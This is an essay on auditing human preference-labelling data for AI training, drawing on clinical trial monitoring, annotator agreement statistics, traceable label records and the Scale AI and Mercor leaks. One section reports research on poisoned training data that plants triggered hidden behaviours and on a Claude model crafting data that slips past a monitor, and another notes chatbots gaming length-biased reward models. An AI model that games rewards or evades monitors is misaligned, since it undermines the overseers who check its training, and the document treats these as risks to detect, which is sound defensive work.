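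Committees are not always worth their cost. In 47 trials compared by a 2016 Cochrane review, using a committee's verdicts instead of those of the trial sites' own assessors made no difference, on average, to the estimated effect of the treatment. This may be because hospital doctors' mistakes often affect both treatment groups equally and so do little to favour either. But if annotators of preference data share a habit, such as rewarding length, the errors it causes will all favour the same kind of answer.

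A laboratory could use the same procedure when annotators disagree about a comparison. The adjudicators would see the prompt and the two answers, but not which model wrote each one or what the first annotators chose. They could settle whether an answer cites a repealed tax law or whether an annotator ignored the guidelines, but they could not settle whether a reply is warm enough in the same way, because that doesn't depend on whether an event happened, as it does with a heart attack. If the adjudicators keep disagreeing on such cases, the guidelines are not specific enough, and the laboratory has to either rewrite them or keep both votes.

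## How much to check and how much error to accept

Second opinions and committees cost money, so a laboratory has to decide how much of an order to check and how many errors to accept. Both decisions depend mostly on the kind of error. A few thousand random choices do little harm to a model, but a few hundred examples that are all biased in the same direction can sometimes change how it behaves.

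### Random errors

Reward models perform surprisingly well when some of their training labels are random. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced part of a training set's labels with random ones, then tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which measure how often a reward model picks the better answer.

| Share of labels replaced | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
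| 25% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

When 25% of the labels were replaced with arbitrary ones, scores stayed close to those with clean labels. About half of arbitrary labels favour the right answer by chance, so only about one label in eight was wrong. Scores on safety questions fell least, probably because the better answer is more obvious there.

Random choices do so little harm because they favour neither answer. If careful annotators prefer answer A 80% of the time and 2% of the judgements are random, the share preferring A falls only to 79.4%. Every measured preference becomes slightly weaker, but none changes direction. If a share *a* of the judgements is random, the laboratory needs about 1/(1 − *a*)² times as many comparisons to measure a close preference equally well. That is about 4% more for the ten random choosers in the example order, and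 78% more if a quarter of the judgements were random. A large dataset may already include that many extra comparisons.

A laboratory that measures only accuracy on a test set could wrongly conclude that bad labels did no harm. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports on two versions of direct preference training with rising levels of label noise. As the noise rose, one version became slightly better at picking the preferred answer in testing and the other became slightly worse, but the answers that the trained models wrote won fewer comparisons in both cases.

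A laboratory that knows its error rate can partly correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference training with this loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = [(1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) − ε L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

Here ε is the share of reversed labels, L(chosen, rejected) is the ordinary loss, and L(rejected, chosen) is the loss with the label reversed. On average, the subtraction cancels the effect of the reversed labels. At ε = 0.5 the labels carry no information, so the denominator is zero. According to the guide, ε is between 5% and 20% in most real annotation.

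The formula assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, and experiments usually do the same. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, tested its method by reversing each pair independently with a probability of up to 30%. Real errors cluster, partly because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement than simple ones, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out. In a vendor's order, they also cluster by annotator. The 2,000 random choices in the example order do little harm if they are spread over every subject, but if they make up all the comparisons about tax law, the model learns nothing about tax law from the order.

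### Errors that lean one way

Errors in the same direction can reverse what a model learns. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) explains that direct preference training, like a standard reward model, learns the log odds of the recorded choices. The model therefore favours whichever answer was chosen more than half the time.

Suppose careful annotators prefer the shorter of two answers 52% of the time, but 5% of all judgements come from people who always pick the longer one. The shorter answer's share falls to 0.95 × 52% = 49.4%, and the model learns to prefer the longer answer. More generally, if a share *a* of judgements always goes to the longer answer, the model learns the wrong preference when careful annotators prefer the shorter answer between 50% and 1/(2(1 − *a*)) of the time. The upper end of this range is 51.0% when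 *a* is 2%, 55.6% when it is 10%, and 62.5% when it is 20%.

Later stages of training can amplify a small bias. If the reward model scores long answers slightly too high, the chatbot can raise its score by writing longer ones. More comparisons from the same annotators won't correct the bias.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* shows that some systematic errors are harmless. It shifted ratings systematically along their scale, and RM-Bench scores stayed between 0.647 and 0.673. This is probably because the shift didn't tie the errors to a feature of the answers, such as length, that a model could learn to favour. The result therefore doesn't show that a shared taste for long answers is harmless.

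### Deliberately corrupted data

A saboteur can choose errors for their effect, and recent experiments suggest that the number of bad examples may matter more than their share of the data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of corrupted data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 5,000 corrupted examples meant to plant a harmless habit, answering in German. These examples alone had no visible effect. After the researchers added 100,000 similar clean examples, the model answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that contained a particular name and on none of the others. Training for just as long on the corrupted examples alone did not produce the habit.

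The same thing happened with more worrying behaviour. In a set of 970 examples, 20% of the answers gamed the criterion that would grade them and the rest were clean. A model trained on this set gave misaligned replies 15.7% of the time under a particular instruction, compared with 6.7% for a model trained only on gaming answers and 4.3% for the untrained model. Under an ordinary instruction, the model trained on the mixed set gave misaligned replies only 4.5% of the time, so a routine test would probably have missed the problem.

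A corrupted batch could pass a laboratory's test between batches but still cause harm once the laboratory mixes it with data from other vendors. However, Clarke and colleagues worked with two small language models and an image classifier, using corrupted data they built themselves. Nobody has shown the effect in data from a vendor.

With 100,000 clean examples, about 500 corrupted ones were enough to plant the German habit. In the example order, two or three annotators would supply that many judgements. Souly and colleagues (2025), cited by Clarke and colleagues, found that about 250 documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes, regardless of the amount of clean data. But preference data seem harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr (2023), whom Clarke and colleagues also cite, found that corrupting less than about 5% of the preference data failed to plant a behaviour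 that worked on every kind of prompt. In the example order, 5% would take 25 annotators working together. Annotators who only pick between two answers also have less control over the data than those who write the answers, so vendors should probably worry more about the written work.

Screening the content may not catch a determined saboteur. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model try to produce examples that would pass a monitor like Anthropic's own and still leave a small research model misaligned. It succeeded, given enough attempts. The test deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise against the monitor, which an annotator normally can't do, and Anthropic uses other defences as well. Still, a clean screening report is weak evidence that the data is free of sabotage by someone who knows how the screen works.

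Deleting bad examples may not be enough either. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted behaviours that Google's Gemini picked up from example answers written by another model. For some small sets of prompts, removing the examples left the behaviour in place, but replacing the answers with ones from a different model eliminated it. The study did not use human labels, but a laboratory that finds a bad batch might do better to have other people redo the work than to drop it.

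Software may help decide which examples to look at first. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a small part of a dataset seems to cause most of the loss of safety after fine-tuning, and this part often looks harmless. Its method compares the change each example would make to a model with the change that unsafe behaviour would make. In a test with insecure code, the method at its best ranked a harmful example above a harmless one 86.5% of the time. That is accurate enough to choose examples for a person to read, but not to accuse the annotator.

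### The usual sample size

The traditional way to decide how many items to check starts from the share of bad ones. If a share p of a large order is bad, the probability that n randomly chosen items are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one bad item, the buyer sets this to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 5% of the items are bad, the buyer needs to check 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad item. If 1% are bad, the buyer needs to check 299, and if 0.1% are bad, 2,995. The size of the order hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. A buyer who checks 299 items and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the order is bad.

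At ten minutes an item and $50 an hour, 299 checks cost about $2,500, which seems cheap for an order of 100,000 items. The formula works well for facts a checker can establish, such as whether an annotator's medical licence is genuine, but it can be badly misleading for preference choices.

One difficulty is that a bad choice can look right. Random choosers made 2% of the choices in the example order, for which the formula gives a sample of 149 items. But only half of their choices are wrong, so even a perfect checker would find errors in just 1% of the order and would need a sample of 299. If a checker recognises only a fraction d of the bad items, the buyer has to replace p in the formula with p × d. For example, if 1% of the items are bad and the checker recognises one in ten of them, the sample grows to 2,995.

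Real checkers also disagree with honest work. Careful annotators who match an answer key 80% of the time agree with each other only 68% of the time. A checker who rejudged 299 items would disagree with about 96 of them if everyone in the order were honest, and with about 97 if the order included the ten random choosers. "At least one bad item" is therefore a useless standard, because the checker will find dozens of disagreements in either case and can't tell which ones come from bad work.

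The formula also doesn't account for who did the work. A random sample of 299 items contains, on average, less than one item from each annotator. If a particular annotator chooses answers at random, there is a 55% chance that the sample includes none of their work. Even if it includes one of their answers, a single disagreement isn't enough to show that they were choosing at random.

Checking a few people thoroughly has the opposite problem. Suppose a reviewer rejudges everything by 20 of the 500 annotators, or 4,000 items. A random sample of 4,000 items from all the annotators would contain about 40 wrong choices by the ten random choosers. But the chance that the 20 people include at least one of those ten is only about 34%. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to pick 129 people.

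### Comparing annotators on shared items

The better approach is to check a little of every annotator's work. The vendor gives some comparisons to two annotators and calculates how often each person agrees with the others. Honest annotators should agree with each other 68% of the time, while someone choosing at random will agree with anyone 50% of the time.

The test separates these people more reliably when there are more shared items. For a random chooser with n shared items, the standard error of the agreement rate, which measures how much luck typically moves it, is √(0.5 × 0.5/n). With 200 shared items this is 3.5 percentage points, so the 18-point gap between 68% and 50% is about 5 standard errors, and confusing the two is very unlikely. With 40, the standard error is 7.9 points and the gap is only 2.3 standard errors, so some confusion is almost certain in a group of 500.

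The vendor could flag every annotator who agrees with others on less than 60% of shared items. Giving each annotator 40 shared items requires a second judgement on 10,000 of the comparisons, which costs about $83,000 in annotators' pay. Giving each annotator 200 requires a second judgement on 50,000.

| Plan | Extra judgements | Extra pay | Random choosers flagged, of 10 | Honest annotators flagged, of 490 |
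|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 shared items each | 10,000 | $83,000 | 8.7 | 52 |
| 200 shared items each | 50,000 | $417,000 | 10.0 | 3 |
| 40 each, then 160 more for anyone flagged | 19,800 | $165,000 | 8.7 | 2 |

Results on forty shared items don't justify firing anyone, because about 52 of the 61 people flagged would be honest. The vendor can use them to choose whom to check further. Under the plan in the last row, other annotators rejudge another 160 comparisons by each flagged person, and the vendor applies the 60% cut-off again to all 200. This costs less than half as much as checking 200 comparisons for everyone, and it catches almost nine of the ten dishonest annotators.

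Alternatively, the vendor could give the same 40 comparisons to all 500 annotators and compare each person with the majority. With so many votes, the majority almost always agrees with the answer key, so honest annotators match it 80% of the time and the gap grows to 3.8 standard errors. This takes 20,000 judgements and yields only 40 different comparisons to train on. Annotators can also share the answers, as they can with any set of gold questions that stays in use for too long.

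For a large general order, catching random choosers may not by itself save enough to pay for any of these plans. If the laboratory knew who the ten random choosers were, it could replace their work for about $17,000, while even the cheapest plan costs $83,000. The laboratory can also train on the second judgements, but the main reason to collect them is that nobody knows beforehand whether there are ten random choosers or a hundred. The case for checking is much stronger in a group of 50 oncologists, where each person supplies 2% of the judgements.

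#### Assumptions behind the test

These figures assume that all honest annotators are equally good, they make mistakes independently, and the shared items are equally hard for everyone. None of these assumptions is quite true. An honest annotator who matches the key only 70% of the time will agree with better colleagues on 62% of comparisons, which is dangerously close to the cut-off. Someone who gets all the ambiguous prompts will also look careless. The vendor therefore has to assign shared items at random within each subject, and should run a pilot to find the normal rate of agreement instead of assuming it is 68%.

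Each annotator should also label items in common with many other annotators. If an honest annotator shares all their items with one person who chooses at random, the two will agree half the time, and their agreement rate won't show which of them is guessing.

Random pairing also protects against collusion by small groups. If the ten random choosers secretly agree on their answers, they match each other every time, but they share fewer than 2% of their double-checked items with another member of the group, so their overall agreement rises only from 50% to about 51%. If they can choose their partners, or if a small subcontractor checks its own people against each other, their agreement can reach 100%.

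A shared AI tool is much harder to deal with. Suppose 150 of the 500 annotators submit answers from the same chatbot, which matches the answer key 80% of the time. They agree with honest annotators on 68% of comparisons, the same rate at which honest annotators agree with each other, but they always agree among themselves. Their average agreement is about 78%, ten points above the honest annotators' average. A vendor that pays bonuses for agreement will reward them, and one that dismisses people who fall far below the average will start dismissing honest annotators.

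The vendor can detect copied answers by looking for pairs of annotators who agree too often. Two honest annotators who share 20 comparisons will agree on all 20 less than once in 2,000 times. Annotators who copy the same chatbot will often agree on all 20, unless it gives them different answers. This check requires the same two people to share a block of items, so the vendor needs to assign some shared blocks as well as pair each annotator with many different partners. Zhang, Pang and colleagues proposed a method that also uses shared items and looks for agreement beyond what a chatbot's own answers explain.

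The test easily catches a saboteur who always picks the worse answer, because that person agrees with honest annotators only 32% of the time. It won't catch someone who works carefully but reverses 5% of their choices, all on one subject, because that person still agrees with others about 66% of the time. To find such a person, the vendor has to compare annotators subject by subject, and even then may have too few items to be sure.

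### What happened when drug trials checked less

Drug companies faced a similar decision about how much to check. Traditionally, a monitor visited each hospital and compared entries in the trial's database, often all of them, with the patients' records. This is called source data verification. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues) cites an estimate that monitoring visits centred on it account for up to 25% of a trial's cost.

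A 2014 analysis for TransCelerate, an alliance of drug companies, covered 1,168 trials. Hospitals or companies later corrected 3.7% of the data that hospital staff had entered. Source data verification led to corrections in about 1.1% of the data, and automatic queries and other reviews led to the rest. The analysis also included 1,376 major or critical problems that the companies' own auditors had found. Only 11% of these related to source data verification, while 39% related to the broader review of a hospital's records, which checks whether staff followed the protocol and documented it properly.

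Sheetz and colleagues concluded that source data verification has a negligible effect on data quality. They had an interest in that conclusion, because they worked for drug companies that would save money by doing less of it and for Medidata, which sells trial software. Their own figures also support continued visits, because they suggest that visits prompted hospital staff to report some side effects they had missed. Comparing two copies of a number can't reveal an event that nobody entered. Hospitals entered up to 11.8% of side effects in the database within a week after a monitor's check, but the share prompted by visits is probably lower, because staff had other reasons to enter events late.

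For a data vendor, the equivalent of source data verification would be checking that the delivered file matches the choices annotators clicked. This would find few accidental errors, because software copies clicks accurately, but it could show that a vendor had altered or invented choices. Most of the effort should go into finding out whether the annotator made a real judgement.

#### Trials of lighter monitoring

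*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports the ADAMON study, which randomly assigned 213 hospitals and clinics in 11 academic trials to either extensive or risk-adapted monitoring. At sites with extensive monitoring, monitors checked all the data for every patient. At the other sites, they confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but checked other important data for as few as 20% of patients, with more checks where they had noticed problems. Independent auditors then examined the patients' files without knowing which type of monitoring each site had received.

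The lighter approach did no worse than the heavier one, within the margin the researchers had set in advance. The heavier approach took 2.1 times as many visits and 2.7 times as much time on site, and it could have reduced the frequency of major problems by at most 8.2%.

But neither approach worked very well. The auditors found at least one major problem in 996 of 1,618 patients' files, or 62%, although the researchers had planned for 5–10%. In individual trials the figure ranged from 18% to 99%. Brosteanu and colleagues think that complicated or badly justified protocols caused many of the problems, and that monitoring can't fix a bad design. Anthropic's harmlessness data had a similar design problem, since careful annotators had to choose between two bad replies when they had no other option. ADAMON also left out high-risk trials, so it doesn't support light checks on an order where a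 mistake could be dangerous.

Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* (2021) combined the results of ADAMON with those of OPTIMON, a French trial of the same question. The risk of a major or critical problem was almost the same under the lighter and heavier approaches, with a ratio of 1.03, but the plausible range was 0.81 to 1.33. In another study in the review, monitors found major or critical problems in 3.8% of participants without annual monitoring visits and in 6.4% with them. The visits cost an extra $2 million, and none of the problems that would have gone unnoticed without them had a serious effect on patients' safety or the trial's results.

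Lighter monitoring depends on knowing where the risks are, and people may misjudge them. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* examined 43 studies and found fewer problems in those that researchers had classed as high-risk, perhaps because they had planned them more carefully. A laboratory that concentrates its checks on medical comparisons should therefore also check a small random sample of everything else.

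#### Statistics that look for fraud

Central statistical monitoring searches the whole trial database for sites with unusual data. It can expose fraud because people are bad at inventing realistic numbers. Someone who makes up blood pressures, for example, may use too many round figures or too few extreme ones. Sheetz and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that central monitoring finds falsified data better than checking entries against hospital records does. But a method that detects every known case of fraud might still miss better forgeries, because the known cases are only the ones that someone caught.

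*Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) reviews many proposed ways to choose which sites to visit, including visits triggered by warning signs in the data. The evidence for triggered visits is still weak. Cochrane's combined estimate from two studies favoured them by a ratio of 1.83, but the range of 0.51 to 6.55 means they could also be worse than regular visits.

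Invented data are harder to detect in preference labels than in clinical trial records. Invented blood pressure readings can contain suspicious digits, but a preference label records only a choice between two answers, and a series of random choices looks much like an honest one. The vendor therefore has to create shared items on purpose, whereas a drug company can often find suspicious patterns in data it has already collected.

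### Tolerance limits and centralised monitoring

A tolerance limit sets in advance how much error is acceptable. Section 3.10.1.3 of ICH E6(R3), in the European Medicines Agency's edition, advises sponsors to set acceptable ranges, where relevant, for the factors most critical to a clinical trial's quality. Each range should mark the point beyond which patients' safety or the reliability of the results could suffer. For example, a sponsor might expect 5% of patients to drop out before the final measurement and set the limit at 10%.

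If the figure exceeds the limit, the sponsor has to find out whether there is a systemic problem and decide whether to act, but it doesn't automatically throw out the data. It should also report important cases and its response in the clinical trial report. It is important for the sponsor to set the limit before the trial starts, because once it has seen a dropout rate of 12%, it will be tempted to decide that 15% was acceptable all along.

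Under the standard, the sponsor should also consider how likely a problem is, how easy it is to detect and how much harm it would do. By these criteria, random choices and deliberate corruption should have very different limits. Random choices are fairly common, but shared items reveal them and a few per cent do little harm, so a laboratory can tolerate that many. Deliberate corruption is probably rare, but it is hard to detect and a few examples may be enough to do harm, so a single confirmed case should start an investigation. For errors that consistently favour one kind of answer, the laboratory needs a limit on the size of the bias, such as how much more often annotators choose the longer answer than a trusted group does on the same items.

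Section 3.11.4.2 covers centralised monitoring, in which the sponsor's trained staff, such as statisticians, examine the data as they accumulate. The standard allows sponsors to use this to reduce or replace hospital visits. It can reveal problems at particular sites or across the whole trial, and help the sponsor decide where to send monitors. The plan to rejudge more work by flagged annotators follows the same logic.

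A laboratory needs figures for the whole order and for its parts, because a problem can show up in only one of them. Suppose 10,000 comparisons in the example order have a second judgement. The ten people who choose at random lower the overall agreement from 68.0% to about 67.3%. That drop could easily be due to chance, so only the individual results will identify them.

The subcontractor that used a script for half of its 20,000 comparisons would do more damage. If the vendor's own annotators rejudged 2,000 of the 20,000, they would agree with the subcontractor on only about 59%, a gap far too big to be due to chance. The agreement rate for the whole order would fall only to about 66%, which the laboratory might attribute to harder prompts. To calculate the subcontractor's own rate, the laboratory has to know which company supplied each judgement.

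## Records that let a label be traced

The usual line in a vendor's file doesn't contain that information. If a laboratory doubts a choice, it also can't tell from the line which version of the guidelines applied or whether a reviewer later changed the choice. Clinical trials keep enough records to answer such questions about a single blood pressure reading.

### From a trial result back to the patient's chart

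Suppose a trial reports that a drug lowered blood pressure by eight points on average, and an inspector wants to check one of the readings behind that figure. The inspector starts with the statistical program that calculated the average and the dataset it used. One row gives a reading of 128 over 82 for participant 014-007 at the third visit. The sponsor doesn't know who this participant is, but the hospital keeps a list that matches codes to names. The inspector asks the hospital for the patient's chart and finds the reading, with the time and a nurse's initials. The inspector then checks the delegation log to see whether the investigator had authorised that nurse to take it.

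In a clinical trial, a patient's chart is a source record. Section 2.12 of ICH E6(R3), in the European Medicines Agency's edition, lists six qualities that source records should have. An attributable record shows who made the observation, and a contemporaneous one was made at the time. An original record is the first one, or a copy verified against it. Records should also be legible, accurate and complete, so a nurse can't leave out a reading because it looks odd.

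The investigator should define which documents count as source records, and where they are, before the trial starts. Otherwise a hospital with two conflicting notes could later present whichever one suited it as the source record. The standard also discourages unnecessary copying between the chart and the trial's database, since each copy can introduce a mistake.

If the nurse types 182 instead of 128 into the database, she can correct it, but the database has to keep the 182. It should also keep an audit trail showing who made the change, when and, where applicable, why. Under section 4, the software should produce this trail automatically, and nobody should switch it off or, except in rare cases, edit it. One such case is when someone has entered a patient's personal details by mistake, and the reason for the edit then has to be logged. The system also keeps a history of accounts and permissions,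 which would show if someone had given themselves the power to change data.

The sponsor has the most to gain from better-looking results, so the standard limits what it can do to the data. The sponsor should not change what hospital staff or patients have entered unless the change is justified and documented and the investigator agreed in advance. It also shouldn't have exclusive control of the data. *Data Governance*, a set of slides by Bregnhøj, a Danish regulator who helped to draft the standard, notes that the final version clarified the reason for this rule, which is that a sponsor with exclusive control could make changes that nobody would detect.

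Sponsors can also distort a result by leaving data out. The standard therefore advises them to set exclusion criteria in advance and to document why they exclude any participant or individual data point.

Appendix C covers the "essential records", the wider set of documents that lets an outsider judge how the trial ran. They include the signed protocol and its amendments, training records, the delegation log, the list of participant codes, monitoring reports and records of rule-breaking. These documents are needed to interpret the source records. For example, someone who finds a blood pressure of 128 over 82 in a chart needs the protocol to know whether the patient should have rested for five minutes first.

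All of this helps inspectors only if they can see the records. Under section 3.6.3, hospitals and service providers agree to direct access, which means permission to examine, analyse and verify the records, on site or remotely. Patients also agree to it when they sign the consent form.

### The record of one comparison

An annotator's click usually goes straight into the vendor's or laboratory's software, so there is no earlier record to check it against. The same is true in clinical trials when patients enter their symptoms in an app, and the protocol then identifies that entry as the source record. In a preference comparison, the first entry is likewise the only evidence of what the person chose, so it has to contain whatever a later checker will need.

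The table below shows such a record for an invented comparison about tax law in the example order.

| Field | Example entry | Dispute it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answers as shown | Full text and layout, with any summary of earlier chats | Whether the annotator saw the same text that the laboratory trained on |
| Order on screen | Answer A on the left | Whether the annotator simply favours one side |
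| Model versions, hidden from the annotator | A from version 4.1, B from version 4.2 | Whether someone who often picks the weaker model is careless or had closely matched answers |
| Guideline version | Version 7, opened 9 March, 13:40 UTC | Whether the annotator broke the rules or followed older ones |
| Annotator code and supplier | A-0317, through subcontractor S-02 | Which company has to answer for the work |
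| Time taken | Opened 14:02:10, submitted 14:11:40 UTC | Whether the annotator had time to read both answers |
| First choice | A slightly better | What the annotator chose before anyone reviewed it |
| Later changes | Reviewer R-012 chose B on 10 March, 09:15 UTC: "more complete" | Who is responsible for the final label |
| Exclusion | Kept (a removal would show the person, date and rule) | Whether the vendor dropped judgements to make agreement look better |

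Suppose the laboratory later discovers that answer B relies on a repealed tax law. With only the final label, the laboratory would blame annotator A-0317, who picked the better answer. The full record shows that reviewer R-012 overruled the annotator, so the laboratory should check the reviewer's other changes.

The text the annotator saw can differ from the text the laboratory sent. If the annotator's window cut off the last paragraph of an answer, a choice that looks careless may have been sensible. The guideline field has to show the version the annotator had when making the choice, which may not be the version that applied when the vendor delivered the batch.

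Later changes to a label need more care than corrections in a trial. The nurse can use the chart to prove that 182 was a typing error, and under E6(R3) a correction should be supported by this kind of record, made around the time of the original entry. But if an annotator decides a week later that B was better after all, no earlier document can show that the first choice was a mistake. The software should therefore save the new choice as a second judgement with its own date. These changes may be common, since people in the small three-day retest repeated only 68% of their choices.

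The exclusion field would have helped readers of the HelpSteer3 paper, because anyone who could see every first choice and every removal could calculate agreement both before and after NVIDIA's filtering.

Storing all this costs almost nothing. A prompt and two answers totalling 800 words take up about 5 kilobytes, and the other fields might add one more. At that size, 100,000 comparisons take up about 600 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Adapting the software and paying someone to look at the records would cost more.

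#### Preventing silent changes

In a clinical trial, the hospital keeps its own source records, so a sponsor that altered its database would risk a mismatch with them. An annotator working from home usually keeps no records, so if the vendor runs the annotation software, it may hold the only copy of the annotator's original choice and could rewrite both that choice and its change history.

The simplest remedy is for the software to send the laboratory a copy of each first choice as the annotator makes it. If the vendor has to keep the full records to itself, it can instead send a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The vendor could send one hash each evening for that day's records, and an auditor could recalculate it a year later and compare it with the laboratory's copy.

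A hash reveals only changes made after it was sent. It would not expose the subcontractor's script, because software can log a script's clicks in the same way as a person's, so the audit trail for those choices might look perfect. The supplier field would still help, because the laboratory could use it to calculate the subcontractor's own agreement rate.

### What existing formats leave out

AI researchers already have several standard ways of documenting data, but most describe a whole dataset at once. The best known is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer a list of questions about why and how they made it, including who collected the data, how those people were paid, what errors are known, and whether the raw data was saved as well as the cleaned version.

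The question about raw data comes closest to covering source records, but a datasheet has no entry for an individual label. A truthful datasheet for the example order could describe the 500 annotators, their pay and their instructions without indicating that ten of them chose at random.

Data cards, which Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson of Google introduced in 2022, are structured dataset summaries for readers with different levels of expertise. They can include how people labelled the data and who the annotators were, but not the history of a particular choice. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz and colleagues, 2022) focuses on annotators and includes a question about how their individual responses relate to the final labels. A good answer would disclose whether a vendor took a majority vote or dropped disputed items. But the dataset's makers write the answer, and a reader can't check it without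 the individual responses.

The FDA asks for more detail about some medical labels. Under its guidance on computer-assisted detection devices, which mark suspicious areas on medical scans, a manufacturer should report how many clinicians decided what the test scans show, their qualifications and experience, the instructions and patient information they were given, and how it combined their readings. In its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA also asks, where appropriate, how much clinicians differed from each other and from their own earlier readings.

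A laboratory could copy that list almost unchanged for an order that uses oncologists. It is more useful than a datasheet in one important respect, because an FDA reviewer reads the answers and can ask questions before the product goes on sale. But the list describes the group and its method, and doesn't call for the time each clinician spent on a scan or a history of changes to each label. It also mainly covers the data used to test a device. A test set may contain only a few hundred scans, so a description of the panel is much more informative there than it would be for 100,000 comparisons.

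These formats are still worth having, because someone choosing a dataset doesn't want to read 100,000 records. The summary should come from the individual records, so that an auditor can check its figures.

### When the records leak

Detailed records are also valuable to thieves and competitors. The documents in which Scale AI accused contractors of cheating were part of a much larger exposure. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through ‘Incredibly Janky’ Document* (Ticong, 2025) summarises Business Insider's discovery that Scale ran client projects through public Google Docs. The reporters reviewed 85 documents totalling thousands of pages.

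Google's files included at least seven confidential manuals on problems with its chatbot Bard, such as its difficulty with complex questions. xAI's files covered at least ten projects, one of which had 700 prompts for improving conversation. Meta's files contained labelled audio clips and standards for expressive speech. The spreadsheets that rated contractors also listed thousands of their private email addresses. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing from its systems.

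Google Docs keeps earlier versions of a file, but it can't identify an editor who hasn't signed in. If annotators were following instructions in any of the files that outsiders could edit, an outsider could have changed how the annotators judged.

#### The Mercor breach

The breach at Mercor in March 2026 was potentially much more harmful. It began with LiteLLM, an open-source library for connecting software to AI services. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), hackers known as TeamPCP stole a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials and published two infected versions of the library. These versions were available for about 40 minutes and could collect cloud credentials and database passwords from any computer that ran them.

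*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" caught up in the attack but did not answer specific questions about what the hackers claimed to have taken. Lapsus$, another hacking group, said it had as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that included what appeared to be Slack messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

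The most detailed account of the stolen data comes from people suing Mercor. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by one of their law firms, describes about 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and internal systems data, and 211 gigabytes of candidate records, including Social Security numbers. The firm's complaint also mentions facial biometrics, background checks, bank details and screenshots from contractors' own devices. These are allegations, and because the volumes match the hackers' claims, they don't independently confirm those claims.

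If the complaint is right, much of the stolen material came from checks on who was working and how. Those 3 terabytes would be about 5,000 times the size of the full comparison records for the example order. A vendor can make its labels traceable while keeping far less personal data.

The laboratories worried about their own methods. The Next Web, drawing on Wired's reporting, says the breach at Mercor may have exposed how its clients select and label their training data. Because Mercor worked for several rivals at once, one break-in could reveal the methods of all of them. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running.

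Contractors started suing Mercor almost immediately. HR Dive found at least four proposed class actions in one California federal court in April, all from independent contractors, and Bindley (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *USA*, counted at least seven overall. The plaintiffs accuse Mercor of failing to protect their data. Hausfeld's complaint also alleges that Mercor used AI to score people and built employment profiles that those people had no meaningful way to see, correct or challenge. Mercor has denied wrongdoing, according to The Jerusalem Post.

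The breach doesn't seem to have hurt Mercor's business for long. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported in July that Mercor had lost Meta's work but was telling investors it could raise money at twice its October valuation. Laboratories probably can't rely on investors to insist that vendors protect records better.

### Coded identities and split custody

Because the hospital keeps the list of names and codes, a leak from the sponsor does patients less harm. Someone who steals the sponsor's database learns that participant 014-007 had a blood pressure of 128 over 82, but not who the participant is.

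A preference project can separate names from results in the same way. The laboratory would hold the comparison records under codes such as A-0317, and the vendor would hold the names, identity evidence and payment details. Each annotator should keep the same code throughout an order so that the laboratory can see all of that person's work. The vendor should use a different code for each client; otherwise, two leaked files could show that the same person had worked for both clients. The laboratory can also keep the old guidelines and leave the vendor with only the current version, so that someone who stole the vendor's files would learn less about the laboratory's methods.

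The vendor could abuse this arrangement by giving one person five codes. An auditor can test for that by looking up the names behind some of the codes, at the vendor's office or remotely, without keeping a copy. If 25 of the 500 codes in the example order were false, checking 59 at random would give about a 96% chance of including at least one false code. The auditor would still have to recognise it as false, which is hard when someone with a genuine passport has lent out their account.

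Codes protect annotators' identities less well when the group is small. If an order uses only one paediatric kidney specialist from Iceland, anyone who sees the country and the specialism can work out the name. The laboratory may need to know that the annotator is a kidney specialist, but it usually doesn't need to know the country.

The LiteLLM malware collected passwords, so using two databases would offer little protection if the same server held the passwords to both. Keeping the databases at different companies, with different staff and credentials, makes it much harder to steal both at once. This separation also helps after a break-in, because stolen database passwords may let an intruder change labels as well as copy them. Nobody has reported that labels were changed at Mercor, but a laboratory with its own copies or hashes could check.

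Splitting the records doesn't protect the identity documents, since a thief who breaks into the vendor's systems still finds them all in one place. The best protection is to delete them. After checking a passport, the vendor could destroy the scan and keep a note of who checked it, when and with what result. However, an auditor couldn't then re-examine the scan. A reasonable compromise is to keep the scans until the auditor has checked a sample and then delete them, unless the law requires the vendor to keep them longer.

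## How pay, pressure and secrecy affect the data

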